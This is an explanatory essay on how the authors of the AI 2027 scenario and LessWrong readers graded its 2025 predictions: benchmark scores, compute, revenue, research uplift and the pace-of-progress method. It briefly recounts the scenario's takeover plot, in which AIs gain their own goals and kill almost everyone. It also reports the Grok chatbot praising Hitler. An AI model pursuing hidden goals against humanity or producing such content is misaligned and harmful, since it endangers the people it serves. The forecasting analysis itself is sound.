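# Grading AI 2027: how a scenario's authors and readers scored its early predictions

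## What AI 2027 predicted for 2025, and why its authors wanted to be checked

On 3 April 2025, five authors published *AI 2027* online (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario describes how AI might advance in under three years from clumsy assistants to superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The authors included dates and numbers so that people could later compare the story with events. Readers on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and forecasting, started doing so in July 2025. Two of the five, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published their own grades for the first year in February 2026.

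Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast interview, Lifland told Filan that Thomas Larsen worked on the scenario with them, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

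The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real one. Through 2025 and 2026 its AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, get better at coding and begin to speed up the company's own research. In early 2027 they come close to fully automating coding, and China steals the files that make up OpenBrain's best model. AI then improves AI so quickly that superintelligence arrives by December. By that point the systems have goals of their own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a short slowdown is enough to prevent this.

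Only the opening pages concern 2025. *AI 2027* calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, it predicts faster progress than those trends imply, to account for AI doing AI research. Grading the 2025 predictions therefore mainly tests the straight-line trends.

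### A story instead of a set of odds

Most forecasters attach a probability to an event and a date. A scenario forecast is instead a single dated story of how things might go, and it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Kokotajlo conceded this to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and said stories were meant to complement ordinary forecasting, not replace it. He said that writing everything out sometimes shows that a possibility is more coherent than expected, and sometimes that it has plot holes nobody can fix.

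Lifland told Filan that the team aimed to make the scenario as plausible as possible at the chosen level of detail. On the big points, such as the timing and the degree of government involvement, the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. For finer details, it had to pick one possibility. In the story, for example, the AIs have one specific set of goals, and Lifland recalled the team giving that set a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

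The year in the title needs similar care. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* uses the usual definitions of the modal year, which is the single most likely year for a milestone, and the median, which is the date by which it has a 50% chance of having happened. The median can be later than the mode when a milestone could arrive much later than expected but only a little earlier. For example, a forecaster might put 10% on the years before 2027, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029, and spread the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after. The mode would be 2027 and the median would fall in 2029.

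The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median estimates were later. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working, and that other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept the 2027 date partly because changing it "would be annoying". Alexander suggested reading the result as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Readers evidently missed this, since in November 2025 the authors added a note about modes and medians to the top of the website "to prevent misunderstandings". The distinction matters for grading because events could move somewhat slower than the scenario and still match what the authors believed.

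### The claims with numbers

The checkable predictions appear in the story, its footnotes, and a side panel whose figures change as the reader scrolls. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers fifteen of them, seven about computing power. Later arguments depend on these fifteen.

| Measure | Figure in the scenario | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Score on OSWorld | 65% | mid-2025 |
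| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% | mid-2025 |
| Computation used to train OpenBrain's latest public model | 10^27 FLOP | late 2025 |
| OpenBrain's annualized revenue | $18 billion | 2025 |
| OpenBrain's valuation | $500 billion | June 2025 |
| AI research uplift | 1.5x | early 2026 |

OSWorld is a benchmark made up of a fixed set of basic computer tasks. According to the footnote with the prediction, OpenAI's Operator agent scored 38% at the time and a typical skilled non-expert human scores 70%. So the authors expected agents to close most of the gap to people within a few months. They meant the original OSWorld. A corrected successor, OSWorld-Verified, has since replaced it, as a reader noted in *Checking in on AI-2027*.

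SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the score is the percentage solved. The best score when the authors wrote the scenario was 72%. Their prediction is in the scenario's tenth footnote, which a LessWrong reader quotes in *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*.

Both predictions were bold, more in their timing than in their direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a separate survey in which the median participant expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 60% on OSWorld by the end of 2025. Those participants were forecasting from lower baseline scores (24.5% on OSWorld), but the AI 2027 team expected about the same results half a year sooner.

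FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications in a computation. The total for a training run is the standard measure of its size. Training GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's public model of late 2025, Agent-0, takes fifty times that, and the company's new datacentres will allow 10^28, which is 500 times GPT-4's total, though AI 2027 rounds it up to a thousand. A footnote lists hardware equivalent to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, $100 billion in spending and 2 gigawatts of power. These claims are precise, but outsiders may struggle to check them because companies seldom publish how much compute a training run used.

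AI 2027 predicted annualized revenue and a valuation for OpenBrain, a fictional company. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate, and valuation is what the whole company is worth at the latest price investors paid. The authors later graded both figures against OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out.

Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up work, and it matters most to the plot because the 2027 explosion depends on it. AI 2027 defines an AI research uplift of 1.5x to mean that OpenBrain makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The measure counts only progress from better algorithms, not from buying more chips, and it includes time spent waiting for experiments. AI research uplift is therefore much harder to raise than coding uplift, which covers only programming.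 If programming takes 40 days of a 100-day project and AI doubles programming speed, the project takes 80 days, so a coding uplift of 2x yields an overall uplift of 1.25x. Neither number appears on a public leaderboard, so estimates come from experiments with programmers or from asking staff how much faster they feel.

The authors also grade themselves on the 80% time horizon, which is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with 80% reliability. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures this horizon. The prediction comes from the forecasting model that accompanied the scenario, as the story itself gives no such figure for 2025.

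### The claims without numbers

Much of the text for 2025 is looser. The agents look good on paper and in hand-picked demonstrations but are "in practice unreliable". They "struggle to get widespread usage", though many companies find ways to fit them into their work. Coding agents sometimes save hours or even days. Readers can recognise 2025 in this description, but the authors didn't specify what failure rate would count as unreliable or how many users would count as widespread, so the same sentences would also have fitted considerably better or worse agents.

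Other passages carried no risk of being wrong. The scenario has OpenBrain write a specification, a document of goals and rules for its model, and train the model to follow it. AI Futures Project later judged that this had already been true at publication and "was an easy one". The price given for the best agents, hundreds of dollars a month, was also current. A footnote cites OpenAI's $200 plan and the coding agent Devin at $500. Some claims fall in between, such as the statement that OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind, which includes a number but can't be graded without first deciding who is leading and at what.

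### Why the authors wanted to be checked

Kokotajlo and colleagues complain on the scenario's front page that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. They say they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could, although this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. They also urged critics to put their disagreements on record. Together, they write, these steps "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". They planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

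Accountability was one of several motives. Lifland told Filan that a scenario also reaches a wide audience, feels more pressing than an abstract argument, and gets people to read to the end. The details that let a grader find the authors' mistakes also make the story more persuasive before anyone has checked it, which is a good reason to grade it.

### The precedent: a scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo had already written a scenario like this in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), written for a workshop, is an imagined history of the following five years. He wrote 2022 first, then wrote 2023 as if his version of 2022 had happened, and so on. He expected the world to diverge from the scenario quickly, and said that anyone who held this against his judgment should produce their own trajectory from 2021, equally detailed and more accurate.

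Much of it held up. He foresaw chatbots that people would pay for, a wave of hype in 2023, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and American export controls on chips to China. For 2025 he wrote that making models bigger was no longer "what's cool", and that developers would instead let them run longer before answering. This fairly describes the reasoning models that arrived, although he also predicted that in 2024 a related technique, having a model write notes to itself, would work much less well than people had hoped.

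Kokotajlo's clearest miss was propaganda. He expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split the internet into four ideological territories by 2026. He told Collier that he "basically missed this", though he remains unsure how large the hidden effect is. He also expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He was roughly right about when agents would arrive but wrong about how developers would train them. He thought they would train language models on games, above all Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems. Some of his other predictions were too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots in 2026, and by his account the number is already in the billions.

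The main outside check came in early 2025, when a LessWrong reader published *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The reader extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marked each as right, partly right or wrong. Nineteen were fully right. The table's yearly rows add up to 9 partly right and 7 wrong, although its total row lists 8 and 6. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, and technical predictions were more accurate than predictions about society.

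The evaluator spent only about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. Lifland did not review every item or endorse every score. The evaluator thought the claim that hype would fade in 2024 was among the worst predictions, but a commenter found it "completely on the money".

Alexander's launch post and the AI 2027 website then used this record to introduce the new scenario. Alexander opens with the 2021 essay and the line "He got it all right", then takes it back in the next sentence and lists errors: the chip controls came in 2022 instead of 2024, AI mastered Diplomacy three years earlier than the essay predicted, and the predicted propaganda never came. The website also admits that the essay "got many things wrong". But Kokotajlo's biography there says that his predictions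 have "held up well", with a link to the one-hour evaluation.

Readers asked Kokotajlo how much his 2021 record should raise their trust in AI 2027. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, asked whether he had made unusually good predictions in 2021 or had simply been watching the right things when few others were. Kokotajlo answered that watching the right things is how one makes unusually good predictions. He added that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the 2021 essay about right at the time, and that AI 2027 attempts something inherently harder by predicting two years of ordinary trends followed by an intelligence explosion.

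### Others who grade themselves

Few AI commentators grade their own forecasts, but the AI Futures Project was not the first to do so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts he had made in March 2025 and judged them too slow. The longest-running example is the annual State of AI Report. Every edition since 2018 has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades each as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line justification. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses out of 69, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. The latest batch, from 2025, had 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. The report warns readers to treat the partials with suspicion, since its authors award them to themselves.

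They are strict about deadlines. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, marked it a miss a year later, and kept that grade after the prediction came true. They say most of their misses are right in direction and wrong in timing. The AI 2027 authors instead measured how late their predictions were by comparing the world's pace of progress with their scenario's. They estimated roughly 65% of the scenario's pace for the 2025 numbers, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised that figure to 70–90%.

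## How the authors calculated the pace of progress, and what they found

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the world needs about a year and a half to cover what the scenario covers in one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo introduced this measure of pace in February 2026 to help forecast when powerful AI will arrive, alongside the models they already used. As the AI Futures Project describes the method, a forecaster writes a detailed trajectory of the future, waits a while, then checks whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If they are roughly on track, the forecaster estimates how fast the world is moving relative to the trajectory and speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match.

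A measure of the pace of progress is useful only if the world is heading in the direction the scenario predicts. If AI companies had dropped coding agents for robotics in 2025, a grader could still have calculated a multiplier from the benchmark scores, but it would have been useless for dating an intelligence explosion that AI programmers are supposed to set off. To check the direction, the authors went through the scenario's 2025 text passage by passage and judged most of it on pace, a judgement on which all the calculations that follow depend.

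### Turning a late prediction into a speed

OpenAI's valuation illustrates the calculation. AI 2027 predicted that it would rise from $300 billion in early April 2025 to $500 billion in June, but it reached $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of the predicted two to three, depending on the day in June, so progress was between 0.33x and 0.5x as fast as predicted. Lifland later gave the authors' own figure as 44%.

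If a target hasn't been met by its deadline, a grader can compare the actual progress with the expected progress. The authors expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score they counted was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That is a gain of 2.5 points out of an expected 13, or about 0.2x the expected pace if we assume linear progress, again as an illustration.

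Measuring misses in time rather than points changes which ones look serious. If a company's revenue triples every year, a figure 10% below the prediction is only about five weeks late. When scores on a benchmark have nearly stopped rising, a shortfall of a few points can last a year.

### Averaging fifteen predictions

The AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 58–66%, and rounded this to "roughly 65%". The same fifteen predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The figures differ because the authors calculated a result for each category and then combined the categories. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, so compute makes up nearly half of a plain average over them.

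Averaging over categories instead of individual predictions can change the result. In a hypothetical case where all seven compute predictions score 0.9x and the other eight score 0.6x, the average over predictions is 0.74x. If compute is one of five equally weighted categories and the other four each score 0.6x, the average over categories is 0.66x.

The authors prefer the lower figure because they are mostly unsure how capable an AI a given amount of compute will produce, rather than how much compute there will be, and they can track capability directly. Their reasoning seems right to me, and the compute grades also rest on the thinnest evidence of any category.

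The average the authors chose made their scenario look worse than either of the others would have. But nobody had fixed the weights in advance, and the gap between 58% and 84% is enough to move the projected start of takeoff by almost a year.

### What the February grade found

The authors counted only what had happened by the end of 2025, so they left out Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out shortly before the grade. When asked about this, AI Futures Project replied that including the two models probably wouldn't have changed the result much, though nobody yet knew their time horizons.

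SWE-bench Verified was the clearest shortfall, and the authors called progress on it "surprisingly slow". Forecasters in the separate survey also expected more. Their median guess for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score was 81%. Other graders counted different scores for the summer, which changes how large the shortfall looks.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation ran months late. Lifland put the average of the two at 80%, so with valuation at 44%, revenue must have scored about 116%. Revenue is probably the better guide, because a private company's valuation changes only when investors agree on a new price, so the grade depends heavily on when a deal closes. Within a few months of the February grade, Lifland thought valuations were roughly back on the scenario's trend, which had a company worth $1 trillion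 by April 2026. The survey's forecasters did worse on revenue than the AI 2027 team, guessing about half of what the leading AI companies together later earned.

Compute growth was mostly on pace, with one possible exception. In the scenario, OpenBrain was training a much larger model by late 2025, but the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had released that model in February 2025, before the scenario was published. The authors also thought that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably all built on the same base model. They stressed that they were extremely uncertain here.

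AI research uplift was well behind, for reasons that turned into the main dispute about the grade.

### Two yardsticks for the time horizon

The 80% time horizon received two scores, 1.04x and 0.66x, for the same measurements. What differs is the line the authors compared them with.

When they published AI 2027, the authors shared a graph of how time horizons would grow if progress matched the scenario's pace. The curve was mistaken because it didn't match what their forecasting model implied. Measured against that curve, progress was 0.66x the scenario's pace. To get the 1.04x score, they used the April 2025 model, took the simulated futures in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and compared progress with a central one. They also adjusted for METR's revision of its set of test tasks.

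There is a good case for using the corrected line, because the exercise is meant to test what the authors believed about AI, and the plotting mistake was not part of that. Selecting futures by the March 2027 date leaves the authors limited freedom, since the date comes from the story, but it does leave some, because many curves reach the same point in March 2027. Some climb steadily, while others stay low through 2025 and rise late, so a world that is on pace with the second kind would be behind the first. Readers in April 2025 also had only the faulty graph, so anyone holding the authors to what they showed the public would use 0.66x.

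The authors disclosed both numbers and said their newer model would have given a figure between them. Using 0.66x instead of 1.04x would lower the overall average by about eight percentage points if the time horizon were one of five equally weighted categories.

The problem gets worse for 2026. In the old model, a central trajectory has the 80% time horizon reaching about three working weeks by the end of the year. In the newer model, a trajectory that the authors built by hand to match the scenario's speed has it reaching about a year, roughly seventeen times as long. Both are supposed to represent AI 2027 running on schedule, and one reader asked which was the prediction. Unless the authors choose one before the results are in, the same measurement could be scored as well ahead of schedule or far behind it.

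### Projecting the takeoff

To turn a pace into a date, the authors stretch the calendar. A footnote to the August update gives the formula, which in general form is:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) ÷ pace

Here 2025.25 stands for the start of April 2025. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become a little over 32, so takeoff begins in December 2027. Superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The table applies the formula to the different averages.

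| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90x | Top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.84x | February, median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75x | February, mean of single predictions; also the authors' working figure in August | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.70x | Bottom of the August range | October 2027 | March 2029 |
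| 0.65x | February headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58x | Bottom of the February range | April 2028 | December 2029 |

The formula assumes that progress will keep the same pace relative to the scenario, but the authors didn't expect it to. They thought training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly in coming years. To correct for this, the AI Futures Project first tuned its forecasting model without the slowdown so that takeoff happened on the stretched dates, then added the slowdown. This moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's contribution to designing better chips, and including it would shorten the takeoff.

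The projected start of the takeoff deserves more trust than its projected length, because the start extends trends that the 2025 data at least measured. The formula stretches the takeoff from one year to about eighteen months based on benchmark scores and revenues from a period when, by the authors' own account, AI was barely speeding up AI research. A constant multiplier may also misrepresent the delay. If AI has to reach some level of skill before it speeds up research much, reaching that level late also postpones the acceleration that was supposed to follow, and the delay grows.

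### The August re-grade

On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a new estimate of the pace of progress in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their estimate ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They used 75% for projections, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in mid-2027. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

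The AI Futures Project had changed what went into the average, so the rise from 65% to 75% or more does not by itself show that progress sped up. It removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures. It skipped the prediction about the largest Chinese company's compute for lack of data. It also estimated uplift separately for publicly released AI and for the AI that companies use internally, whereas in February it had compared a single estimate with both of the scenario's figures.

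Dropping predictions whose dates have long passed is reasonable when measuring the current pace. But SWE-bench Verified had been among the worst results, so removing it would have raised the average even if nothing else had changed. Some of the increase is real, because revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up, but the published totals don't separate the two effects. A new low score, for a survey measure of public attention to AI, lowered the average. The authors called that prediction their biggest error.

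Between February and August, the date projected by the plain formula, which doesn't correct for slower growth in compute, moved from December 2027 to August 2027. February's corrected projection had takeoff beginning in mid-2028, a year later than August's mid-2027 date for the Automated Coder, but the two aren't directly comparable because the August projection leaves out the correction. Kokotajlo gave the result little weight. He moved his forecast for the Automated Coder one month earlier because of it, and noted that a pace of 60% would have meant early 2028.

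Beyond the quantitative predictions, the authors found the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very close to events. They found its account of mid-2026 less accurate. In the story, China's leadership recognizes the importance of AI, merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the security level the story gives OpenBrain, which is enough to keep out major criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The story's claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind was more accurate, as the authors cited an estimate of seven months.

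### The dispute over uplift

In the months after the February grade, one critic argued that the 65% average obscured the most important result. The authors had given themselves only 17% on AI research uplift, which drives the story's intelligence explosion. The critic said the average mainly reflected measures further removed from what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and datacentre construction.

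Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% is a pace and doesn't mean that uplift was 17% of the predicted level, and the critic corrected the piece. The pace was so low because they had revised their estimate of uplift at the start. After they wrote the scenario, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. The authors then lowered their estimate for early 2025, and the AI Futures Project told another reader that their estimate for late 2025 ended up about where they had originally placed early 2025.

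An example with partly invented numbers shows how this affects the grade. Suppose the authors believed that uplift was 1.3x in April 2025 and predicted 1.5x for early 2026, but it actually rose from 1.13x to 1.33x. That is a rise of 0.2, exactly as predicted, but a grader who measures from the assumed 1.3x sees a rise of only 0.03, or 15% of the predicted pace.

The reply succeeds against anyone who took 17% to mean that AI's effect on research was growing at a sixth of the expected speed, but it doesn't put the scenario back on schedule. The explosion depends on the level that uplift reaches. If uplift starts lower, it reaches that level later, and the delay depends on how fast uplift grows. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that the gain from AI coding help (the uplift minus one) doubles every five months. At that rate, overestimating the gain by a factor of two causes a five-month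 delay. Because that delay is fixed, it is wrong to represent it by multiplying the whole timeline. The authors conceded in August that the pace measure fits uplift less naturally than it fits the other categories.

The critic was also right that uplift is more directly relevant to the plot than a company's valuation. Kokotajlo answered that revenue is also closely tied to real-world capability and had exceeded the scenario's figures. Giving uplift more weight is difficult because so little is known about it. A later METR study found coding uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, reported an average of 4x, but they probably overestimate, and their work differs from that of the developers METR studied. Kokotajlo settled on 2x, partly in deference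 to another researcher's private estimate.

New evidence in November 2026 made the low grade out of date. METR, which had unusually close access to Anthropic, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said anything from 1.3x to 3x would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7x speedup due to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

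The estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be less than 1.3x. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. If METR's central estimate is right, the measure that lowered the February average most is now ahead of the scenario, and the 65% was a poor guide to the part of the scenario that matters most.

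## Where the graders disagreed: deadlines, benchmark versions and loose wording

In 2025, readers on LessWrong reached opposite verdicts on two of the scenario's predictions, scores of 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified. They disagreed even though benchmark scores should be easier to grade than uplift, since companies publish them and anyone can compare them with the scenario.

*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* appeared in mid-July, three and a half months after the scenario. It reported a top score of 45.2% on OSWorld, up from 38.1%, and 75% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had just announced a new agent without giving an OSWorld score, and the author guessed that it fell short of 65%, because companies usually advertise a jump that large. The author thought the two milestones might take six months instead of three, and that stretching the whole timeline by the same factor would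 put self-improving AI in 2029 instead of 2027. The post also warned against taking such early results too seriously, because one delayed model release could change them.

The July author was also reacting to a tracker that another reader had posted in May, which claimed "100% accuracy" for the scenario so far. The tracker's resolved items were obvious (better agents are expensive), very general, or already true in April 2025 of agents such as Devin and Operator, so the scenario would have scored high almost whatever happened.

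In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* said the predictions were late by "weeks, not months". By then Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the post said scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on OSWorld-Verified. New models explain part of the difference between the two posts, and choices about what to count explain the rest.

### When "mid-2025" ended

Kokotajlo and colleagues put both predictions in a chapter headed "Mid 2025" and gave no end date. In a comment under the July post, Lifland said the numbers were for the end of each period, which for mid-2025 meant the end of August. He admitted that he "never made that clear anywhere" and that the middle of the period was also a natural reading.

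The scenario's side panel starts at August 2025, which supports Lifland's account of the deadline, though explaining a deadline after the first poor results invites suspicion. He added that waiting until August probably wouldn't change the direction of the result. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so the direction didn't change.

The deadline matters more for measuring how late a prediction was. An agent built on GPT-5 passed 65% on OSWorld-Verified on 3 October, 183 days after AI 2027 came out. If the deadline was the end of August, the forecast was 150 days and the result took 22% longer. If the deadline was the end of June, the forecast was 88 days and the result took more than twice as long. The July author allowed that the chapter could also run to the end of September, which would make the agent three days late.

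### Many attempts or one

The October post's 82% score for Sonnet 4.5 relied on parallel test-time compute, which means running many attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The post also listed Claude Opus 4.1 at 80%, presumably with parallel attempts, while AI Futures Project had used 74.5% for the same model.

One commenter doubted that the higher scores should count. Anthropic hadn't said how many attempts it ran, and it had used up to 256 on another benchmark, so solving a problem this way might cost more than paying a person. The commenter added that the model that picks the best attempt might work poorly outside the software projects in the test. The October author replied that benchmarks measure capability, not cost, and that before 2025 no amount of money would have bought these results. Another reader noted that the top score on the official leaderboard, which gives every model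 a similar setup, had been 75% since June.

The plot of AI 2027 is a good reason to count parallel attempts, because OpenBrain has enormous computing resources and would run a hundred attempts at a research problem to get one that worked. A grader who wanted to know how useful agents were to ordinary customers would have more reason to exclude parallel attempts.

A grader has to apply the same rule to the starting and final scores, and the choice of starting score affects the grade a great deal. The commenters found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model before the scenario came out, scored about 62% with one attempt and 70.3% with parallel attempts. The best entry on the official leaderboard was 65.4%. The authors' stated starting point of 72% is higher than all of these, so it was probably also a parallel-compute score. If so, their grade compares a starting score that had extra compute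 with a final score that didn't.

| Scores counted | Start | Best by end of August 2025 | Gain, out of the gain needed to reach 85% | Pace, if progress is linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 62.3% | 74.9% | 12.6 of 22.7 points | 0.56x |
| Parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 9.9 of 14.7 points | 0.67x |
| The authors' February figures | 72% | 74.5% | 2.5 of 13 points | 0.19x |

Progress was well behind the scenario under either consistent rule. But the authors' figures make it look about three times slower than either.

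All of these scores may also be too high. The original SWE-bench came out in October 2023, well before the training cutoffs of recent models, and one reader cited research suggesting that models partly remember the solutions. The effect on the pace depends on whether memorisation grew between April and August, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

### A benchmark that changed underneath the prediction

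The October author mistakenly compared the OSWorld prediction with OSWorld-Verified scores, and corrected the post after a commenter pointed out the difference.

The commenter thought the new version of OSWorld was easier, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original and 35.8% on the successor. The commenter put the best October score on the original at perhaps 55.6%, which would mean progress about 46% slower than predicted. The October author answered that OpenAI's Operator scored lower on the new version, 31% compared with 38%, and that the maintainers had changed the benchmark to fix bugs. The commenter then found that another agent's results also varied between versions, and withdrew the claim that progress on OSWorld was obviously too slow.

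The substitution seems defensible to me, mainly because the original benchmark was unreliable. It checked answers from live websites against fixed expected answers, so an agent could do a task correctly and still fail if the website had changed. One reader expected scores to stall at around 70% for this reason, only five points above the target. But a score of 65% may not represent the same level of skill on both versions. The October author assumed that skilled people score about 70% on each, and the commenter doubted that anyone had tested people on the new one.

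Comparing gains avoids some of this problem. AI 2027 predicted a rise of 27 points, from 38% to 65%. On OSWorld-Verified, the better of the two older models started at 35.8% and Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4%, a rise of 25.6 points, which is close to the prediction but about a month late. The 70% score of 3 October is weaker evidence than it looks, because that agent made ten attempts at each task and kept the best. Counting that score as a hit means accepting both the benchmark version and the use of parallel compute.

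### One month late, or a third slower

A one-month delay is 25% of a four-month forecast. The October author accepted this and extended the same 25% delay to the rest of the scenario. Events set in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would then happen in June, after 26 months. The author didn't consider a five-month delay drastic.

The commenter measured speed instead. AI 2027 predicted a gain of 15 points on SWE-bench Verified in five months, from a starting score of roughly 70%, or 3 points a month. Sonnet 4.5 brought the actual gain to 12 points after six months, or 2 points a month. Progress was therefore 33% slower than predicted, even counting parallel attempts.

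The October author replied that a 33% slowdown would still only move the date from January to August 2027. That calculation mistakenly makes the wait a third longer. At two-thirds of the speed, everything takes 50% longer, so 21 months become 31.5 and the date moves to November 2027. The commenter was right that the slowdown was enough to turn two years into three.

Both calculations also treat the last few points as no harder than the earlier ones. The commenter noted that the best parallel-compute score had risen only 1.8 points between May and September. At that rate, the remaining 3 points would take almost seven more months. That forecast was better. A reader who has tracked the scenario since then wrote in 2026 that, by the companies' own figures, models had plausibly reached 85%, but 10 to 12 months after the mid-2025 target. The October post was still right that a model came within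 three points of the target a month late.

### Verdicts on loose wording

The authors marked most of the scenario's text as on pace in February, and many of these verdicts are easy to accept. Computer-using agents did struggle to find users, and OpenAI advertised its new agent with an animation of it booking a trip, much like the burrito order in the story. Where the text was more specific, the authors sometimes graded its general meaning instead. They had written that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. They did not find especially heavy use of this kind, but they judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct because agents were working more autonomously. As evidence, they cited more than tenfold growth over three months in the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

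Other phrases were too vague to be proved wrong. In the scenario, companies update their models "frequently", and the authors counted more frequent releases in the prediction's favour. One reader gave it a B or B-minus, having imagined models retrained every day or week on the latest news. The authors replied that the scenario places that kind of continual learning in early 2027. Another reader asked how statements about Agent-1, OpenBrain's internal model of late 2025, could be mostly correct when the authors' own graph seemed to give Agent-1 an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month, which no real model had reached. As this question shows, a description can fit a much weaker system than its authors had in mind.

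The MechaHitler incident was harder to grade. The scenario said that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler in public posts. AI Futures Project called this a potential counterexample but left it undecided, because a footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users didn't prompt or encourage, and Grok's posts were partly prompted and partly its own. The group wrote the footnote in advance, so it is entitled to use it, but a partial miss would have been a fairer grade than none, because by its own description the incident was as extreme as the earlier ones and only partly prompted.

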